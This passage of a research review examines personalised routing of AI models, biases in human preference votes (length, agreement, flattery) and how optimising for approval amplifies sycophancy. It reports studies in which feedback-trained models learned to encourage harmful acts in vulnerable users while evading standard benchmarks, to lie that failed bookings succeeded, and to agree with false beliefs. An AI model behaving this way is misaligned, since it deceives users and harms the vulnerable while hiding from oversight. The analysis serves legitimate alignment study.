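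The team also kept 30% of the users out of training to imitate newcomers. Accuracy fell by about two points on the simulated datasets and rose slightly, to 78.0%, on Arena. Arena had eleven voters, so only about three were held out. Because the user's list made almost no difference on Arena, the good result there may show only that the router does about as well without information about a user's taste.

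### PersonalizedRouter

*PersonalizedRouter* (Dai, Feng and You, 2025) uses a graph whose nodes are users, questions, AI models and types of task, such as mathematics or summarising news. Links join users to tasks, tasks to questions, and questions to models. The link between a question and a model records how well the model did, either as a score that combines quality with cost or as a yes or no for whether its answer was the user's favourite.

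The router treats its choice of model as a missing link. After two rounds of calculation, it combines the lists for Ana, the task and her new question into one list, and compares this with each model's list to estimate which model should have the "favourite" link to the question. In training, the correct model counts as 1 and all the others as 0. Training therefore needs more than ordinary votes between two answers, because someone has to choose the best of all the available answers to each question.

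Most of the choices in the experiments came from two kinds of simulated user. Nine users were formulas with different weights for quality and cost. Another nine were short character descriptions. The team gave these to a language model, DeepSeek-V3, and told it to pick the answer it was most satisfied with. One character, like Ana, likes natural, warm answers, and another is an engineer who likes simple, direct ones.

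With ten models to choose from, PersonalizedRouter picked the character's favourite 44.7% of the time. The best alternative, RouterDC, which doesn't take the user into account, did so 40.7% of the time, and random guessing would do so 10% of the time. With the cost formulas, PersonalizedRouter scored 0.255 on average and GraphRouter scored 0.221. A perfect choice every time would score 0.304.

Dai and colleagues then built a larger benchmark, PersonaRoute-Bench, with 1,000 users made from cost formulas and another 1,200 made by having three language models each play 200 characters under two sets of instructions. PersonalizedRouter found the user's favourite 31.3% of the time, compared with 19.6% for the best alternative method. But each character counts as six different users, so some of what the router learned may be the tastes of the three language models rather than those of the characters.

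The router had more difficulty with new users. The team left three of the nine simulated users out of training and gave the router a sample of their choices only when testing began. In the test with characters, it was right 31.3% of the time, slightly ahead of the best alternative at 29.4%. In the test with cost formulas, it scored only 0.070, below the 0.101 scored by RouterDC, which ignores who is asking. Evidently, relying on a poor estimate of a new user's taste can give worse results than ignoring that user's taste.

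The team also recruited 40 real people and prepared 80 questions with ten answers each. PersonalizedRouter predicted their favourites 43.8% of the time, and RouterDC 41.3%. Even if everyone answered all 80 questions and the team kept a fifth of the choices for testing, as in its other experiments, the margin of error would be about four points. The two routers also differ in their whole design, so the 2.5-point gap doesn't measure how much knowing the user helped.

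### Simulated users and real ones

*LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) compared the two personal routers directly. Its free software runs more than 16 routers on the same questions and models. One of the other routers, EloRouter, always picks the model with the highest overall rating, regardless of the question or user.

For the first comparison, DeepSeek-V3.1 played 200 characters and chose between pairs of answers. GMTRouter came first with 68.8%, followed by PersonalizedRouter with 67.9% and EloRouter with 66.4%. The team then collected votes from 15 real people on Slack, who compared answers from ten models in 40 conversations. On the eight conversations kept for testing, PersonalizedRouter scored 83.1% and EloRouter 82.2%, while GMTRouter came sixth with 70.7%.

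Feng and colleagues describe the benefit of knowing the user as consistent because a personal router came first both times, but the Slack result hardly supports that. The 40 conversations contained 234 comparisons in total, so eight of average length would contain about 47. On a test of that size, a lead of 0.9 points is less than one comparison, and the margin of error is around 11 points either way. A test this small could easily miss a real benefit of several points, so the result doesn't rule one out either.

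GMTRouter's drop after the first comparison shows why simulated users are weak evidence about real ones. If the team had stopped there, it would have recommended the wrong router for its 15 users. Feng and colleagues reach the same conclusion and recommend testing personal routers on real feedback.

Simulated characters also tend to be too alike. In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) found that when a language model plays people described by broad traits, its preferences vary less than those of humans. They simulated a more varied population from reward models, which are programs trained to score answers as human judges would. Their benchmark tests how well a method can make up for one person's missing feedback with data from similar users. The simulated population's variety is still artificial, so it can't show how much real people differ.

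Even averages over many simulated people can be wrong, and one person's taste is harder to predict than a group's average. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared a language model's survey answers with those of real respondents by ranking the questions by average answer. The rankings from two random halves of the real respondents had a correlation of 0.98, while the model's ranking and the real one had a correlation of 0.71.

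Simulations can still show whether a method would find a taste that exists, because the researcher knows the right answer. In *APM* (2026), a benchmark for personalising the style of answers, a router that had to infer preferences from a user's history scored 1.79 with one language model, compared with 2.88 for a version that did not have to infer them. Routing was the best of the methods tested, but it lost much of the possible benefit because it had to infer what the user wanted.

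### Learning while answering

All of these routers learn from votes already collected. A new user has none, so a live router has to learn while answering their questions. *Learning to Route LLMs from Implicit Cost-Performance Preferences via Meta-Learning* (Zeng, Tang and Ding, 2026) prepares for this by training a router, MetaRouter, on many different preferences about cost and quality. MetaRouter treats each preference as a separate task and learns to adapt to a new one after a few interactions. That can help with a user who dislikes high prices, but not necessarily with one who prefers blunt answers.

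If the router starts by sending Ana to a warm model and she is satisfied, it may never learn that she would have liked a blunter one more. In *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning*, Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant (2026) deal with this by giving uncertain models the benefit of the doubt. For every question, their router picks the model with the lowest value of

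cost − λ × optimistic chance of satisfaction

The optimistic chance is the router's best estimate plus an allowance for uncertainty. For each model, the router calculates the cost minus λ times this chance, and it picks the model with the lowest result. Suppose a cheap model costs 0.1 and has an estimated chance of 0.60 with an allowance of 0.20, while an expensive one costs 0.8 and has an estimated chance of 0.90 with an allowance of 0.02. If λ is 1, the results are −0.70 for the cheap model and −0.12 for the expensive one, so the router picks the cheap model. If λ is 10, they are −7.9 and −8.4, so it picks the expensive one.

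The number λ rises after an answer that Ana dislikes and falls after one she likes. If the target is to satisfy her 80% of the time, one bad answer raises λ about as much as four good ones lower it. Over a long enough series of questions, the router provably meets its target with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The proof assumes that one of the available models is already known to satisfy the user more often than the target requires. There may be no such model for a newcomer with unusual tastes.

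Anjarlekar and colleagues simulated three users who asked the same questions but had different preferences. A router that learned about each user separately cost less than one that combined their feedback, and both kept all three users satisfied often enough. In another experiment, a language model scored five real models' answers to 100 questions for correctness, relevance, completeness, clarity, conciseness and safety, and a fixed formula calculated satisfaction from the scores. A live router would have to estimate those six scores before any model had answered.

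The method also gives every past rating the same weight, as if a person's taste never changed. If Ana wants encouragement while she is planning the café and plain figures once it is losing money, the method will keep choosing encouraging models for her until enough new ratings outweigh the old ones.

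## What votes reward besides quality

Even a router that predicted all of Ana's votes correctly would give her the best answers only if she could recognise them. Suppose she asks how many new cafés close within three years, and two models give different figures. She doesn't know the answer, so she can't tell which figure is right. She can see which answer is longer, tidier, more confident or closer to what she hoped to hear, and she may vote on that instead.

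In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Surge AI, which sells human ratings to AI developers and so has an interest in finding fault with free ones, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. One winning answer included a made-up quotation from Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. Arena's votes can't be as close to random overall as Surge AI's figure suggests, because P2L learned from them and still matched the most accurate single model on LiveBench.

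A large experiment at Alibaba suggests that votes reward correctness along with something else. For *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained programs to predict which of two answers people prefer, using 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where readers vote on answers. With more data, the programs got better at spotting planted errors, and the larger ones also got better at picking the correct answer in subjects such as mathematics and coding. They did not steadily improve at predicting subjective preferences, including Arena votes. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to style, which influenced the programs' predictions less as the programs grew, while some of the voters favoured longer or richer answers. People may also disagree about open-ended questions, which would limit any program's accuracy.

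### Agreement with the user

A common explanation for sycophancy is that people vote for it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants. To look for its cause, they labelled features of the answers in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people compared answers, and used a regression to estimate which features made people choose an answer. People tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Some forms of sycophancy also increased when they optimised Anthropic's Claude 2 more strongly to score well on a model trained on human preferences.

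An answer that matches the user's beliefs is a good answer if those beliefs are right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) therefore checked both whether the user's claims were valid and whether the answer agreed with them, in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three collections of human choices and kept those in which the user had made at least one claim, which left 41,783 graded examples.

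A language model labelled each claim, for example as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable. It then scored how far each answer went along with the user:

- 0 for a strong challenge
- 1 for a soft challenge
- 2 for a clarifying question
- 3 for a neutral answer
- 4 for leaving out a relevant concern
- 5 for implied endorsement
- 6 for explicit endorsement

To check the grader, the team had three people judge 299 answers for inappropriate agreement. The grader matched their majority view on 92% of the answers.

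For each collection, the team calculated how often the preferred answer had the higher score and subtracted how often it had the lower one. A positive difference means people tended to prefer the more agreeable answer.

| Collection | Who chose | Instances | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers acting as the user | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
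| Arena | Visitors | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 10,964 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. People in Community Alignment chose among four answers, so the chosen answer was compared with each of the others, giving 32,891 pairs.

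Bhattacharjee and colleagues think these results weaken the claim that people generally vote for flattery. Ties were the most common outcome, and the gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, it was 14.2 points in Arena and 14.5 in HH-RLHF. If people generally voted for flattery, agreeable answers should win consistently, and the clearest evidence should come from users who were wrong.

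The team also counted cases of inappropriate agreement. In Arena, only the preferred answer had this fault in 10.9% of pairs, and only the rejected answer had it in 8.8%. The opposite fault, challenging a valid claim, had a larger effect. When just one of two Arena answers had that fault, that answer lost about three times in four. Some of the general preference for agreeable answers may therefore come from people who were right and didn't want to be corrected.

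However, Arena voters favoured agreement with invalid claims about morals or relationships by 23.4 points, well above the gap for valid factual claims. Ana might make such a claim if she wrote that her partner was a coward for asking about their savings. The gap was +3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The team reported only groups of more than 100 comparisons, so the margin of error on the Arena figure could be as wide as 19 points either way. Chance may also have inflated that figure, since it stands out among many groups. But Arena voters also favoured agreement on contested moral claims, by 19.6 points, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

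The gap also varied with the user's attitude. On valid claims, it was 21.8 points for Arena users who seemed defensive or wanted validation, and 13.4 for those who invited criticism. When users who invited criticism were wrong, they slightly preferred the less agreeable answer (a gap of −3.5 points). As the stakes rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

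Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute such differences partly to who was choosing and what they had been told to do. HH-RLHF's crowd workers imagined themselves as the user, whereas Arena visitors choose between answers to their own questions. A personal router would also learn from people asking their own questions, so the Arena results are the best guide to what it would learn, including the large gap on moral claims.

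The measurements are rough. When the team repeated the grading with two other language models, any two graders agreed on which answer was more agreeable, or called a tie, in only 54% to 61% of answer pairs. Random grading errors tend to shrink a gap, so the true gaps may be larger. The overall Arena gap was between 8.6 and 10.2 points with all three graders. An agreeable answer may also be friendlier or longer than the other answer, or come from a better model, and any of these could be why it won.

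Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, reduced this problem by using a language model to rewrite answers so that one feature became stronger and the rest stayed much the same. To test flattery, they used 100 questions that expressed an opinion. A flattering version might begin "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" Three people judged each pair of answers, and the majority chose the flattering version about half the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Obvious praise therefore neither helped nor hurt much. But the flattery was aimed at someone else, and the judges might have responded differently to praise for their own opinions.

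Three language models that judged similar pairs chose the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time. PersonalizedRouter and some other personal routers were trained partly on the choices of language models playing users. Those models had different instructions from the three judges and may not share their preference, but if they do, a router trained on their choices could favor flattering models more than real users would.

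### Length, lists and bold text

Voters' preference for long answers can be stronger than their preference for agreeable ones. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained the same NVIDIA base model into an assistant, and visitors compared the assistants without knowing which was which. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Some of this preference is reasonable, because the lowest-rated assistant gave about a fifth of its answers in fewer than 150 characters, which is often too short to be useful.

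Arena's staff developed a statistical correction for length and formatting, known as style control, which LMSYS (2024) published that August. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain how it works. They add the differences in style between two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄)))

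The four z values compare the answers' length and their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For length, the starting point is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the two answers' combined length makes the difference relative. An answer of 520 tokens (words or word fragments) against one of 500 gives 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33, although both are 20 tokens longer. The method then divides each feature by its standard deviation so that the weights g₁ to g₄ are comparable. It estimates the weights and the models' scores together from the votes, and can separate them because a model's answers vary in length from battle to battle.

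In 2024 the weight for length on Arena was 0.249, and the other three weights were about 0.03 or less. Between two models with equal scores, an answer one standard deviation longer should therefore win about 56% of the time. Suppose model B wins 60% of its battles against model A, and its answers are typically longer by that amount. B's lead in the ordinary ranking is 0.41, but about 0.25 of this comes from length. With the remaining lead of 0.16, B should win only 54% of battles if the answers were equally long.

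When Li and colleagues applied the correction to Arena's leaderboard, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on hard prompts.

*RSI Arena* reports a more recent case. After the first round of voting, each agent received the votes on its own assistant and had three more days to train it. Visitors then voted on the new versions. NVIDIA's own assistant, NVIDIA Instruct, took part in both rounds unchanged.

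| Assistant | Round 1, uncorrected | Round 1, style control | Round 2, uncorrected | Round 2, style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Instruct | 1,182 | 1,094 | 1,134 | 1,054 |
| Trained by GPT-6 Astra | 1,161 | 1,095 | 1,041 | 1,061 |
| Trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 796 | 887 | 1,053 | 1,019 |

Between the rounds, the DeepSeek-trained assistant went from a median answer of 61 tokens to one of 508. It ranked last in the first round. In the second, it ranked second without style control and fourth with it, behind the two other assistants in the table and one trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Its style-controlled score still rose a great deal, so the new version improved in more than length and formatting. The order is uncertain, because the ranking used only 1,096 votes and the MiniMax-trained assistant led the DeepSeek-trained one by just 11 points, a predicted win rate of under 52%.

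Style control puts NVIDIA Instruct and the Astra-trained assistant about level, but NVIDIA Instruct won 39 and lost 18 of the 65 extra battles that Huang and colleagues arranged between them. Whether the correction is fair depends on what the longer answers contained. Li and colleagues point out that explaining a problem step by step can make an answer both longer and more accurate, in which case style control would treat a real improvement as a difference in style. They planned randomised trials to measure the effect of style directly.

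The correction also removes only the effects of features that someone thought to measure. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, April 2025) extends it to emoji and to positive or negative tone, but warns that a positive tone may go along with better answers. The estimated weights also changed between rounds of *RSI Arena*, so they are not fixed facts about human taste. In the first round, lists and bold text had larger weights than length. In the second, length had the largest weight and bold text had almost none.

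Arena's leaderboard has used style control by default since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. Arena left it off the web search leaderboard that August, after noticing that style affected votes differently there. Arena also removes votes on prompts that try to make a model reveal its name and, since September 2025, votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary. A rival leaderboard from Scale AI, a data company, corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting, according to the company's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

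Arena's changelog lists no correction for agreement with the user, which is much harder to measure than length. In October 2026 Arena added an Alignment Index, which ranks AI agents by failures such as unauthorised actions and falsely reporting a task as complete. The index uses records of agents' work and doesn't change how Arena counts votes between two answers.

Programs trained on votes can exaggerate these biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 human comparisons from the training data of four reward models. When only one answer used lists, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The reward models favored jargon much more strongly than people did. On pairs rewritten to differ mainly in jargon, the models' scores contradicted the human majority's choice more than half the time.

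The team reduced the problem by training the reward models on extra pairs that marked the answer with the exaggerated feature as the loser. Across five features, this lowered how often the models disagreed with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. P2L is less exposed to the problem because it takes only the prompt and the models' names as input. GMTRouter also takes the answers as input, so it could learn to treat jargon as a sign of quality.

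### Choosing which model to submit

AI companies can exploit voters' tastes by submitting models tailored to them. The news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* recounts that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Arena in April 2025, confusing users who found it worse than models ranked below it. Meta had submitted a version customised to appeal to voters. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made this clearer and promised to add the public version and update its rules. Later that month Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the month before the release. They argued that companies could inflate their scores by testing many variants and publishing only the best result, which partly reflects luck. Several of the team work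 at Cohere, which submits its own models to Arena. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* counters that any company may test several variants, and that the advantage is only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes and disappears as new votes arrive. Arena still permits private variants and hasn't followed Singh and colleagues' recommendation to publish all their scores. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* explains that when a company releases a privately tested model, its score is marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. New votes can correct a lucky score, but they won't remove the advantage of a model designed to appeal to voters, because new voters have much the same tastes.

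### What remains in one person's votes

A public ranking averages many people's votes, which cancels individual quirks if they point in different directions but doesn't cancel a bias that most voters share. A personal leaderboard keeps both the individual quirks and the shared bias.

Suppose model A gives slightly better answers than model B, so A would be 0.2 ahead if people voted only on quality. B writes longer answers, which adds 0.3 to its score with the average voter. B is also more approving, which adds 0.4 to its score with Ana and subtracts 0.4 with Ben, who dislikes the approval.

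| Who is voting | B's score minus A's | Chance that B wins |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote only on quality | −0.2 | 45% |
| The crowd | −0.2 + 0.3 = +0.1 | 52% |
| Ana | −0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = +0.5 | 62% |
| Ben | −0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.3 | 43% |

The crowd already ranks the worse model first, and Ana's personal leaderboard puts it further ahead. Ben's leaderboard ranks the better model first, but only because his dislike of approval outweighs the shared taste for length. Personal voting can therefore make a router less sycophantic for some people. In real data, Arena users who invited criticism slightly preferred the less agreeable answer when they were wrong.

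More votes from Ana would measure B's lead of 0.5 more precisely but would not correct her ranking. Shrinking her result towards the crowd's would bring B's lead closer to 0.1 but leave B ahead. If most voters share Ana's taste for approval, the crowd's result will reflect it too, because averaging their votes would not remove it.

Style control could remove the 0.3 for length, using a weight estimated from everyone's votes. Ana's 0.4 is harder to handle, because a personal service has good reason to respect her preference for warm language but should sometimes resist her preference for being told she is right. The service would need a separate measure of how often B agrees when it shouldn't to tell the two preferences apart.

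## What happens when a system maximises each person's approval

If a service sends every question to the model that the user is likeliest to approve of, some people will get more agreement than they would from one model chosen for everybody, and others will get less. The following model illustrates why, with invented numbers. Suppose a user's approval of an AI model is

approval = quality + weight × agreeableness

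Agreeableness is how readily an AI model goes along with people, whether or not they are right. In this example, a user's score for a model is its quality plus its agreeableness multiplied by the user's weight. Only the weight differs between users. Model P has a quality of 70 and an agreeableness of 10, and model Q has 60 and 40. A user with a weight of 0.1 gives P 71 and Q 64, so a personal router sends that user to P. Ana, with a weight of 0.6, gives P 76 and Q 84, so the router sends her to Q.

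A service with one ranking for all users would pick the model with the higher average approval, so its choice would depend on how many users are like Ana.

| Users with the high weight | One ranking picks | Agreeableness, one ranking | Agreeableness, personal routing | Quality, one ranking | Quality, personal routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | P (72 against 68) | 10 | 16 | 70 | 68 |
| 50% | Q (74 against 73.5) | 40 | 25 | 60 | 65 |

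If 20% of users have the high weight, a single ranking gives everybody P, and personal routing moves that 20% to Q. If half of users have it, a single ranking gives everybody Q, and personal routing moves the other half to P. The single ranking switches from P to Q when about 47% of users have the high weight. Personal routing therefore concentrates agreement among the users who reward it, and it can raise or lower the total amount of agreement. Arena's voters favour the more agreeable answer on average, but that average doesn't show whether most people mildly prefer agreement or a few strongly prefer it.

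With a formula like this, the best model changes only at certain weights. *Causal LLM Routing* (Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, 2025) proves this for routers that balance accuracy against cost. Here, the best model switches from P to Q at a weight of one third. Two users with weights of 0.32 and 0.35 have almost the same taste but get different models, and a router with few votes can easily put either user on the wrong side of that threshold. Above one third, a stronger taste makes no difference. A user with a weight of 6 still gets Q, because no model in the pool is more agreeable.

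### When optimisation raises sycophancy

Training a model on people's approval has no such ceiling, because training can change the answers themselves. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it makes a model more sycophantic. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that a reward model scores highly. In the idealised version that they analyse, training changes the probability of each possible answer y to a prompt as follows:

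new probability = old probability × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

Here r(y) is the answer's score, and β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. Z is the average of exp(β × r) over the old model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. For any bounded measure g of an answer, it follows that

change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(β × r)) / Z

The covariance is over the old model's answers. It is positive if answers with a high g also tend to have a high exp(β × r).

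Now take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let g be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects it. If the old model agreed with probability p, the result becomes

change in the chance of agreeing = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(β × r) over the agreeing answers and m₀ is the average over the correcting ones. Training raises sycophancy on this prompt exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

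Suppose the old model agreed with the false belief 30% of the time (p = 0.3), and agreeing answers score 1 while corrections score 0. Training raises the rate to 54% when β is 1 and to 76% when β is 2. If the old model never agreed, p would be zero and the rate would stay at zero after training.

When β is small, only the average scores matter, and sycophancy rises if agreeing answers score higher on average. When β is large, a few very high scores can decide the outcome. Suppose corrections all score 0.5, nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, and the tenth is charming enough to score 3. Agreeing answers then average 0.3. If the model starts out agreeing 30% of the time, setting β to 0.1 lowers that rate to 29.7%, but setting it to 1 raises the rate to 43%. A reward that favours correction on average can therefore make a model more sycophantic if training optimises it strongly enough.

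Shapira and colleagues show that if the reward model reproduces people's choices perfectly, the average score of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers equals the average log-odds that people choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one. Lopsided votes count heavily in this average. If agreement wins 60% of the votes in nine out of ten pairings but only 1% in the tenth, the average is slightly below zero, so the reward slightly favours correction.

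They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, since that person may hold the false belief. They have not tested this, but personal routers learn mostly from users' votes on answers to their own prompts.

One team tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and correcting answers did on the majority.

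The theory also provides a remedy. Whenever m₁ is larger than m₀, the developer subtracts a penalty of ln(m₁/m₀)/β from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues proved that this is the smallest change to the trained model that stops sycophancy from rising on the prompt. In the example with the charming answers and β at 1, the penalty is 0.57, which brings agreement back to 30%. The developer needs a program that reliably detects both the false belief and the agreement, and Shapira and colleagues did not test the remedy.

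### The best of N answers and the best of N models

A developer can also optimise for approval without any training. In best-of-N selection, a model answers the same prompt N times, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues proved a similar result for this method:

change in the average of g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

U is the share of the model's possible answers that score no higher than the given one. Raising U to a high power makes it tiny for all but the top-scoring answers, so selection makes whatever those answers have in common more frequent. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief in 30% of its answers and corrects it in the rest. If agreeing answers always score higher, the highest-scoring of four answers agrees unless all four are corrections, so the rate of agreement rises to 76%. If corrections always score higher, it agrees only when all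 four answers do, and the rate falls to 0.8%.

To check this, the team sorted prompts by whether agreement or correction had the higher average reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had the higher reward and fell on the others.

A router resembles best-of-N selection because it picks from what already exists without changing it. An operator could draw N models at random from those on the market and always use the one with the highest predicted approval. The same formula would then apply, with models in place of answers and g as each model's rate of agreement. A larger pool would make the service more sycophantic whenever a user's favourite models were more agreeable than the rest.

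The analogy with best-of-N selection is limited because that method compares finished answers, whereas a router has to choose a model before any answer is written, as *OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out. A router can therefore exploit only lasting differences between models. Suppose each of ten models agrees with Ana's false claim 30% of the time, at random. If the service generated all ten answers and showed her an agreeing one whenever there was one, she would get agreement 97% of the time. With a router, she would get it 30% of the time, whichever model it chose. If the models' rates ranged from 10% to 50%, the router could reach 50% at most.

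The models in a real pool are not drawn at random either. Ten versions of one company's model offer less variety to select from than ten unrelated models. A router with only a few of Ana's votes will often fail to pick the model she would approve of most, which weakens the selection for agreement and for every other quality she favours.

### Training on users' approval

The best-known experiment on training for users' approval used models that are now well out of date. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started mainly from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The model talked to simulated users, and other language models decided how these users would rate its answers. The team trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones and repeated the process.

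At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful behaviour. In conversations resembling therapy, the model learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft. When a booking tool failed, it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. On political questions, it came to agree with even the most extreme views.

The team then changed the therapy setting so that only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model received a short text about each user, which hinted that the users who rewarded it were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This resembles the split between P and Q, except that a single model produces both behaviours.

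Such targeting is hard to notice. If 2% of users get a harmful answer every time, the rate of harmful answers across all users is only 2%. The targeting model scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Countermeasures had mixed results. Adding conventional safety data did little in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings but began to talk users out of travelling.

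Williams and colleagues designed their simulated vulnerable users to reward harm, so the experiment shows what training does when such users exist, but not how common they are. They expect separate models trained for each user to behave even worse, but did not test any. A router can't create such behaviour, but it could send the same 2% of users to the most approving model in its pool, and averages over all users would hide that just as well.

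Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters in three of the same settings for a direct follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. Half the simulated users were vulnerable. In one conversation, a 23-year-old aspiring fashion model asked about taking up smoking to stay thin, and the trained chatbot replied "you'd be a fool not to try".

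The team measured how much more harmful models' answers to vulnerable users were than their answers to other users. In the therapy setting, this gap was smaller for larger models, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between model size and gap. In the other two settings, the gap was larger for larger models, with correlations of +0.81 for advice about harmful habits and +0.72 for politics.

To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues made the advice setting more like the therapy setting, one step at a time. They told the chatbot that it was a therapist, described the vulnerable users as vulnerable, and finally removed the differences in writing style between the two kinds of user. After all three changes, larger models again tended to do better. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit warning, but they are also better at noticing from a user's phrasing that the user wants validation.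 Ana's phrasing might therefore be enough to get her special treatment, even without a user profile.

Tests before training gave little warning. Three models of different sizes from Alibaba's Qwen family started with no gap and ended with a large one. Of seven safety benchmarks, only the one for sycophancy strongly predicted the outcome in the advice setting, and it did not predict it in the therapy setting. All the users were again simulated, and the models were far smaller than today's leading ones.

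*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a Meta experiment with real users. The researchers trained a program to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's answers would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a message. They then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, giving predicted hearts a different weight in each version. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

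| Weight on hearts | Hearts, compared with baseline | Helpfulness score, compared with baseline | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase was a rise from about 0.1% of answers to 0.128%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The word "bye" became more common because users often give hearts to farewells, and the version trained hardest for hearts sometimes said goodbye at every turn. Both versions trained for hearts were more cheerful than the baseline, asked about half as many follow-up questions and scored lower on safety.

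Han and colleagues' experiment shows that optimising for real people's approval can make a model less helpful and less safe. They did not measure agreement with false claims, and because they optimised for all users together, the experiment provides no evidence about targeting individual users. Their predictor also gave low scores to some justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

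An operator could use such a predictor without any training. When Han and colleagues scored ten versions of their chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, the versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rates at which real users gave them hearts.

### What "20% safety misalignment" measures

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of learning personal preferences and reported that personalisation can cause up to 20% "safety misalignment". This figure describes a reward model, which only scores answers, so it is not the share of answers that became unsafe.

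Researchers took a reward model that was already good at recognising safe and well-reasoned answers and trained it further on one user's choices. They then tested it on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Accuracy on the safety and reasoning pairs fell by up to 20%. A model that had picked the better answer in 90 of 100 safety pairs could therefore drop to roughly 70.

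The decline occurred on two datasets of synthetic preferences. Accuracy hardly changed on the third, in which five real people had chosen between summaries of Reddit posts. Those five mostly agreed with one another, so the program had few individual differences to learn. The 20% figure is therefore the worst result for users whose tastes were artificial and often opposed.

The same study shows that a shared reward model can fail people with unusual tastes. One simulated user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time, and a reward model trained on everyone's choices predicted that user's choices badly. Training a separate reward model for each user solved this problem. The best method overall, which learned shared and personal preferences together, was up to 6% more accurate than separate reward models but worked less well for this user.

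A router that scored sample answers with Ana's own reward model could have the same fault and be worse at identifying which models answer safely, though the models themselves would be as safe as before. GMTRouter doesn't work this way, since its trained weights are the same for every user. Nobody has measured whether routers of its kind have a similar problem.

### How early votes narrow later choices

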